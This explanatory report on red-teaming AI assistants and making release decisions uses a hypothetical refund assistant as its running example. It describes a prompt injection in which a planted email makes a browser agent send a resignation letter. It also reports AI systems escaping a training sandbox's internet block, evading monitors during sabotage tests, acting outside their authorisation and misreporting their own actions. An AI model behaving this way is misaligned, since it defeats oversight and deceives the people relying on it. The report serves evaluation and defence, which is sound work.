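*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes how a 2024 benchmark of software flaws loses its value. By 2026, developers have repaired most of the flaws and published explanations, which newer models may have memorised from their training data. The benchmark also lacks the kinds of flaw that have become common since 2024. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an analysis called BenchRisk found that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity". A company can slow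 this decline by keeping its test suite private, but its own engineers will still fix the failures the tests reveal one by one.

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) measured how well old attacks work on a new model. Mitra's software evolved attacks against four generations of Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, by repeatedly altering and combining the most promising prompts. The attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. When Mitra replayed each generation's attacks on the other generations, they succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time.

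Attacks made for Gemma 3 succeeded more often than ever. But a team that had built its suite on Gemma 2 would have seen the attack success rate drop from 19.0% to between 4.5% and 6.7% after switching to Gemma 3, and might have concluded that the new model was much safer. Most attacks seem to work well only on the model they evolved against, since attacks on newer generations also did badly against older ones. The drop therefore doesn't show that Google had fixed the weaknesses the Gemma 2 attacks exploited.

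A fixed suite of general requests can reveal a large regression, even though it greatly understates how often fresh attacks succeed. Mitra claims that static benchmarks would have missed the rise and fall in vulnerability entirely, but the paper's own baseline contradicts this. Four hundred HarmBench requests that the software hadn't evolved succeeded 5.2% of the time on Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, 11.3% on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4. Nobody had tuned these requests to one generation, which may be why their success rate still rose and fell.

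The evidence is limited to three runs per generation, too few for any difference between two models to be statistically significant. In a small audit, a larger judge model confirmed only 74% of the "harmful" labels. The success rate also depended heavily on how success was defined. An earlier version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, and by that measure 44% to 46% of the replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 3. If the retailer changes its definition of a successful attack, it should rescore the old version's replies before comparing them with the new ones.

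### Keeping some attacks fresh and others hidden

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a persistent regression set and a fresh set. Results on the persistent set can be compared across versions, and the fresh set can reveal weaknesses that the old tests no longer catch. The retailer should also withhold some successful attacks from the engineers who make the repairs.

Suppose testers find 40 ways to obtain a false refund. They give the engineers 25 and hold back 15. After the repair, the assistant resists all 25 attacks the engineers saw, but 9 of the other 15 still work. The engineers have fitted the repair to the attacks they were given. This check works only if the held-out attacks differ in substance from the others, because a slightly reworded copy of a known attack is too easy to block.

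A team can also overfit to a suite unintentionally by choosing the version with the best score. Suppose engineers write 20 versions of the system prompt, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and run each version on 100 tests. If the results are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one version fails no more than one test. The team will pick that version, but its apparent failure rate of 1% or less will be due to luck. On held-out attacks, it should fail about 5% of the time. The held-out set loses this advantage if the team tests every small revision on it. Once engineers have studied a held-out failure, the attack that caused it belongs in the ordinary suite, and the testers need to replace it with a new one.

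Replacement tests can be faulty too. Dong and colleagues kept a generated test only if a baseline assistant behaved unsafely with the planted page and safely without it. Tests that defeated GPT-5-mini, the stronger of two baselines, later succeeded more often against other assistants than tests that defeated only the weaker Qwen3-8B. The team can also renew some old tests with little effort by varying the dates of planted pages, which made the pages only slightly less effective when Dong and colleagues tried it.

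Replacing tests makes it harder to compare results over time. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* likens a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods statisticians update as people's purchases change. They can connect the old and new series by pricing both baskets in the same month. Similarly, the retailer can run the old and new tests once against the same version of its assistant. If the old tests give a failure rate of 4% and the new ones 9%, the difference comes from the tests, apart from random variation.

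### Continuous automated red teaming

Writing new attacks by hand for every update is slow, and some developers have automated the search. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a system for Atlas, a browser in which an agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes attacks on this agent. Before finalizing an attack, the model sends a draft to a simulator, which shows how the agent would reason and act if it read the text. The model then revises the draft and tries again. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's model has an advantage over them.

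In one attack, the model placed an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work, and it had already released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. When it observes outsiders using a new technique, it can reproduce the technique in its own tests.

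*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar sequence at Google DeepMind. The company tested defences with fixed attacks and then adaptive ones, trained Gemini on adversarial examples, and ran another adaptive evaluation on Gemini 2.5.

OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the Atlas update, so readers can't tell how much it helped. It reports that its automated attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. That is good evidence that automation finds new flaws, but weaker evidence that retraining removes them. An agent trained repeatedly against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's methods. To check for this, a developer can test the agent against a different attacking model, or against people, not involved in the training. The retrained agent is also a new version,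 so the developer has to rerun the regression suite and the ordinary tasks. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

The retailer could run a smaller system overnight. An attacking model would get the same number of attempts each night against the staging copy, and in the morning a tester would reproduce any successes and add them to the suite. The number of attempts has to stay fixed, because more attempts would produce more successes even if the assistant hadn't changed. The team should also run the attacker against the deliberately flawed copy from time to time, to check that the attacker still works.

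Monitoring can supply more tests. When a suspicious email arrives from a real customer, the team can remove the personal details and replay it in staging. It should keep the email in the suite even if the assistant resisted, because the next version might not.

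## Turning results into a release decision

If the retailer decides what counts as good enough only after seeing the results, a manager who wants to launch can excuse almost any of them. The manager can call a rude reply an exception, or a false refund a bug to fix in the next version. The team can prevent this by writing a decision rule before testing starts. For each harm, the rule gives the rate the retailer will tolerate, the evidence it needs and the action that follows.

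### A rule for the retailer's assistant

The retailer has four options: release the assistant as planned, release it in a limited form (with fewer permissions, languages or customers), fix a flaw and rerun the affected tests, or hold the launch.

| Harm | Tolerated level | Evidence needed for release | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 1 in 200 ordinary emails | At most one rude reply in 950 unrelated past emails | Fix and retest, or release with staff checking replies |
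| Justified refund refused | 1 in 50 justified requests | At most three refusals in 390 unrelated requests | Fix and retest |
| Unauthorised refund | 1 in 1,000 hostile emails, and 3,000 euros before payments stop | The payment service rejects every refund without a warehouse scan, and two independent attack campaigns find no false refund | Hold after any reproduced false refund; if a campaign is unfinished, release with a person approving each refund |
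| Disclosure of another customer's data | No known route | The lookup tool rejects every request for a stranger's record, and the same campaigns find no leak | Hold |

An assistant that is rude in 1 of 200 emails has just under a 5% chance of producing no more than one rude reply in 950 emails. It has about the same chance of producing none in 600, so passing either test gives the same assurance. But a good assistant is more likely to pass the longer test. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, it passes the 950-email test 92% of the time and the 600-email test 74% of the time. The team can therefore allow one rude reply without weakening the test, as long as it uses 950 emails and sets that limit beforehand.

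Based on its cost estimate for refunds, the retailer needed evidence that would cut the odds of an unsafe assistant from even to one in twenty. If its testers defeat 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of acceptable ones, the retailer needs two independent campaigns in which they fail to defeat the assistant. If the testers defeat the deliberately flawed copy only 56% of the time, the retailer needs five.

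The team should also leave timeouts out of the count. If the connector times out on 80 of the 950 emails, the retailer has only 870 results.

### When a payment limit outweighs more prompts

Suppose the retailer has money for one more precaution. It could extend its clean run from 500 independent prompts to 2,995, which would lower the upper bound on the success rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. Or it could build the automatic stop that suspends refunds once it has refunded 3,000 euros without matching returns.

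Testing more prompts would improve the retailer's estimate of how often attacks succeed, but it wouldn't reduce the loss when one does. A fraudster with one working email and 100 addresses could collect 18,000 euros at 180 euros a time. The automatic stop limits him to about 3,000 euros, even if he has found a trick that none of the testers thought of.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this kind of check a shield. Another system verifies that each of the AI's actions is safe before it is carried out. The paper cites an AI system for cooling data centres, where such checks helped keep conditions within safe limits. It recommends shields mainly against honest mistakes, but the retailer also faces people who will look for gaps in the shield. A warehouse scan may prove only that a parcel arrived, so a fraudster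 could return a box with a brick in it. Someone could also trigger the automatic stop on purpose to delay honest customers' refunds.

There is no equivalent of the warehouse scan for rudeness, because a list of banned words would miss a sarcastic reply and block one that quotes the customer's own insult. The retailer must therefore rely on a sample of replies, which is acceptable because a rude email does limited harm and staff can apologise for it.

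### Building a safety case and attacking it

A decision rule shows whether the test results met their thresholds, while a safety case explains why an assistant that meets those thresholds is safe enough. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires the argument and its evidence to address a given application in a given environment. The retailer's main claim might be that the assistant can't lose more than 3,000 euros to refund fraud in customer email before someone intervenes. Smaller claims would support it, such as that the payment service checks for a scan and that an alert reaches a member of staff at night.

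The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for collecting the evidence:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful behaviour, those that keep attackers out and those that maintain the others over time.
3. Document the evidence that they are sufficient, with third parties either gathering some of it or assessing it.
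4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

The fourth step comes before the decision, so a developer with good test results but no plan to repeat the tests isn't ready to decide. AISI wrote the principles for developers of frontier models, but the retailer can follow the same order, adding its retest triggers at step four.

A red team can supply evidence for the case and also attack the case itself. In the DeepMind procedure, testers start with the written argument that the safeguards are adequate, identify the assumptions it depends on, and run tests to find where those assumptions fail. When an assumption fails, the developer either shows that the case still holds without it or repairs the safeguards.

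A tester working for the retailer might choose to test the assumption that the automatic stop limits losses to 3,000 euros. The tester finds that the counter resets at midnight, so a fraudster can take 3,000 euros at 11 p.m. and another 3,000 an hour later. No library of prompts would have revealed this flaw, because it is in the counter. The retailer can now fix the counter, or decide that it can afford to lose 6,000 euros and rewrite the claim.

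Shah and colleagues would also give testers advantages over real attackers, such as looser filter thresholds, and keep them separate from the people who built the safeguards, who may have the same blind spots as the safeguards. Methods for turning such tests into a number that clearly permits or forbids a release are "underdeveloped", they write, and early safety cases will probably rely heavily on qualitative evidence.

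### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to get such a number. Its hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. The safeguards can let some harmful answers through, as long as getting them takes so long that most novices give up.

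Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Testers try to get each one answered using any wording they like, and a grader scores the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

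Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and needs *r* answers, the work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time that it takes to evade the safeguards for those *r* requests. The two versions of the assistant are then related by:

*p*_with safeguards(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without safeguards(*r*/*Q*)

The novice makes the same progress, but later. The developer combines this with experts' estimates of how many people try each year, how long they persist and how much damage each success causes. It then subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody released the assistant.

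Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and each needs 100 answers from the AI, which takes 20 days at five a day. An attempt has a 20% chance of success if the person gets all 100 answers and no chance otherwise. Testers needed 40 more days to evade the safeguards for 100 requests. Finding the same knowledge without AI takes 80 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year |
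|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 10% | 0.2 |
| No assistant | 80 | 5% | 0.1 |

The protected assistant adds 0.1 successes a year. If each causes 10 million euros of damage, the added risk is 1 million euros a year, which the developer compares with the limit it set in advance. But if real attackers need only 10 extra days, and 40% of them would persist for 30 days in all, expected successes rise to 0.8 and the added risk is seven times as high. The estimate depends on how well the testers represent the attackers, and on a guess about how long attackers would persist, which the developer can't check by red teaming.

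Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They argue that a developer can make each of its false assumptions err on the side of caution. One such assumption is that attackers will make the same requests in the same order despite the safeguards. Too much caution is also a problem, because a model that constantly overstates risk will be "crying wolf".

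The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below the limit, has testers continue their work after release, and corrects the deployment within a month if the estimate is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation, a method that defeats all the safeguards appears after launch, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a correction within a month is soon enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and leave faster harms as an open question.

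Refund fraud is one of those faster harms, since a single email can be enough. Even with close monitoring, there can be a long delay between an alert and a stop. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. The retailer's assistant could pay out many refunds in that time, so the case for releasing it should depend on the automatic stop, not on how quickly someone reads an alert.

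### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, its first. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

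OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and chose a limited release. Ordinary users would get Astra with safeguards that OpenAI expected to obstruct some legitimate work. A small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions, and wider access for defenders would follow. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the general release was also staged, with selected organisations first and paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days.

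This resembles the retailer's option of letting the assistant draft refunds that a person approves. OpenAI restricts the most dangerous function to people it has chosen, so it can defend a narrower claim about them, and the safeguards have to hold only for everyone else. The restriction does less about a second danger that OpenAI names, harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. OpenAI guards against those with training and with monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to.

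OpenAI published much of the evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds and described new automated attacks. Six days after launch, it revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI did not state in the announcement or the launch summary what refusal rate Astra had to reach, or how many hours of failed attacks would be enough. A reader can see that 91.5% is better than 59%, but not whether 85% would have stopped the release. On 1 September, OpenAI already considered the safeguards sufficient, although it described a new wave of red teaming as still under way. Two days later, it reported that it had performed new rounds to validate the improvements. The later tests may well have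 confirmed the judgement, but the public documents don't show what result would have reversed it.

### The successor that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also faulted how the model described its work to users, and in some tests it reported its own actions inaccurately.

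The model had improved in other ways. According to Mint, it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI appears to have treated staying within authorisation as a separate requirement, much as polite replies can't make up for a false refund under the retailer's rule.

Readers can check less of this decision than of the Astra release. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations but doesn't identify them. The press accounts give no scores or pass mark, and they don't specify how much of the evidence came from red teaming rather than other internal tests.

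The decision still matters because it shows that test results can stop a release. None of the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had done so. But when a developer announces only that a model fell short of "the bar", outsiders can't tell whether the same bar will apply to the next model.

### What the rules require

Official requirements settle only part of the release decision. In the European Union, the AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to test their models adversarially and document the tests. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to define acceptable risk in advance, to use outside evaluators in most cases, and to update their assessment when something undermines its justification. Because the Act's testing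 duty applies to the model, the retailer can learn little about its own refund tool from a supplier's compliance.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues voluntary guidance for companies. Its 2024 generative AI profile cautions that tests before deployment may not match the conditions of use. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) was a draft for public comment. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) commented on the previous draft and asked for red teams to work in realistic deployment environments.

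*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the frameworks of twelve AI companies and observes that new legislation increasingly makes these voluntary documents part of reporting requirements. A company may then have to report on its own framework, but if it also wrote the thresholds, the law hasn't set how safe a system must be.

Developers also differ in which version of a model they test. In a comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on the versions they released. It does not record this for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4.

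### Who chooses the tests

A sceptic may accept every procedure so far and still object that developers will choose tests they expect to pass. The retailer could set a generous limit, leave out Turkish, or hire testers who have never thought about how to commit fraud. It could also repeat the test until the assistant passes by chance. An assistant that is rude in exactly 1 of 200 emails has about a 5% chance of passing the 950-email test once, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five independent runs.

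Setting criteria in advance prevents some of this. If the retailer dates its rule, records every run and limits the number of retests, nobody can quietly change the pass mark or discard four failures. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds on measured safeguard performance make transparent release decisions possible. Those decisions are transparent to outsiders only if the developer discloses the thresholds.

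A rule can still be too lenient from the start, and it can't cover a harm that nobody foresaw. The retailer should therefore be free to tighten the rule at any time in response to new findings. Loosening it should require a written reason and approval from someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024) argues that AI developers shouldn't be the only ones to set risk thresholds. For a refund assistant, the finance and data protection staff could provide a modest version of that check.

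Independent testers are also useful because people may not try hard to break a product their employer wants to sell. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, paying them a bonus for success, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. They would also hide the test requests from the team that builds the safeguards. OpenAI took a related precaution in Astra's static jailbreak tests by drawing half the prompts from an attacking model that hadn't supplied any training data. This guards against overfitting, but OpenAI still chose the attacking model.

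Outside testers can depend on the developer too, for access, time and the next contract. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024) recommends giving third parties enough authority to determine the methods and scope of an evaluation. Without that authority, even an honest independent team may run a test that the developer has made too easy. Bonuses can also distort the work if they lead testers to collect many simple successes and neglect a rare, expensive fraud.

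Independent testers can also lack knowledge or time. The retailer's own fraud staff may know tricks that an outside firm would miss, and Apollo Research had only three days with Astra. The retailer would do better to use both groups, agree on their hours and access before they start, and let the outsiders report a false refund directly to the person who can hold the launch.
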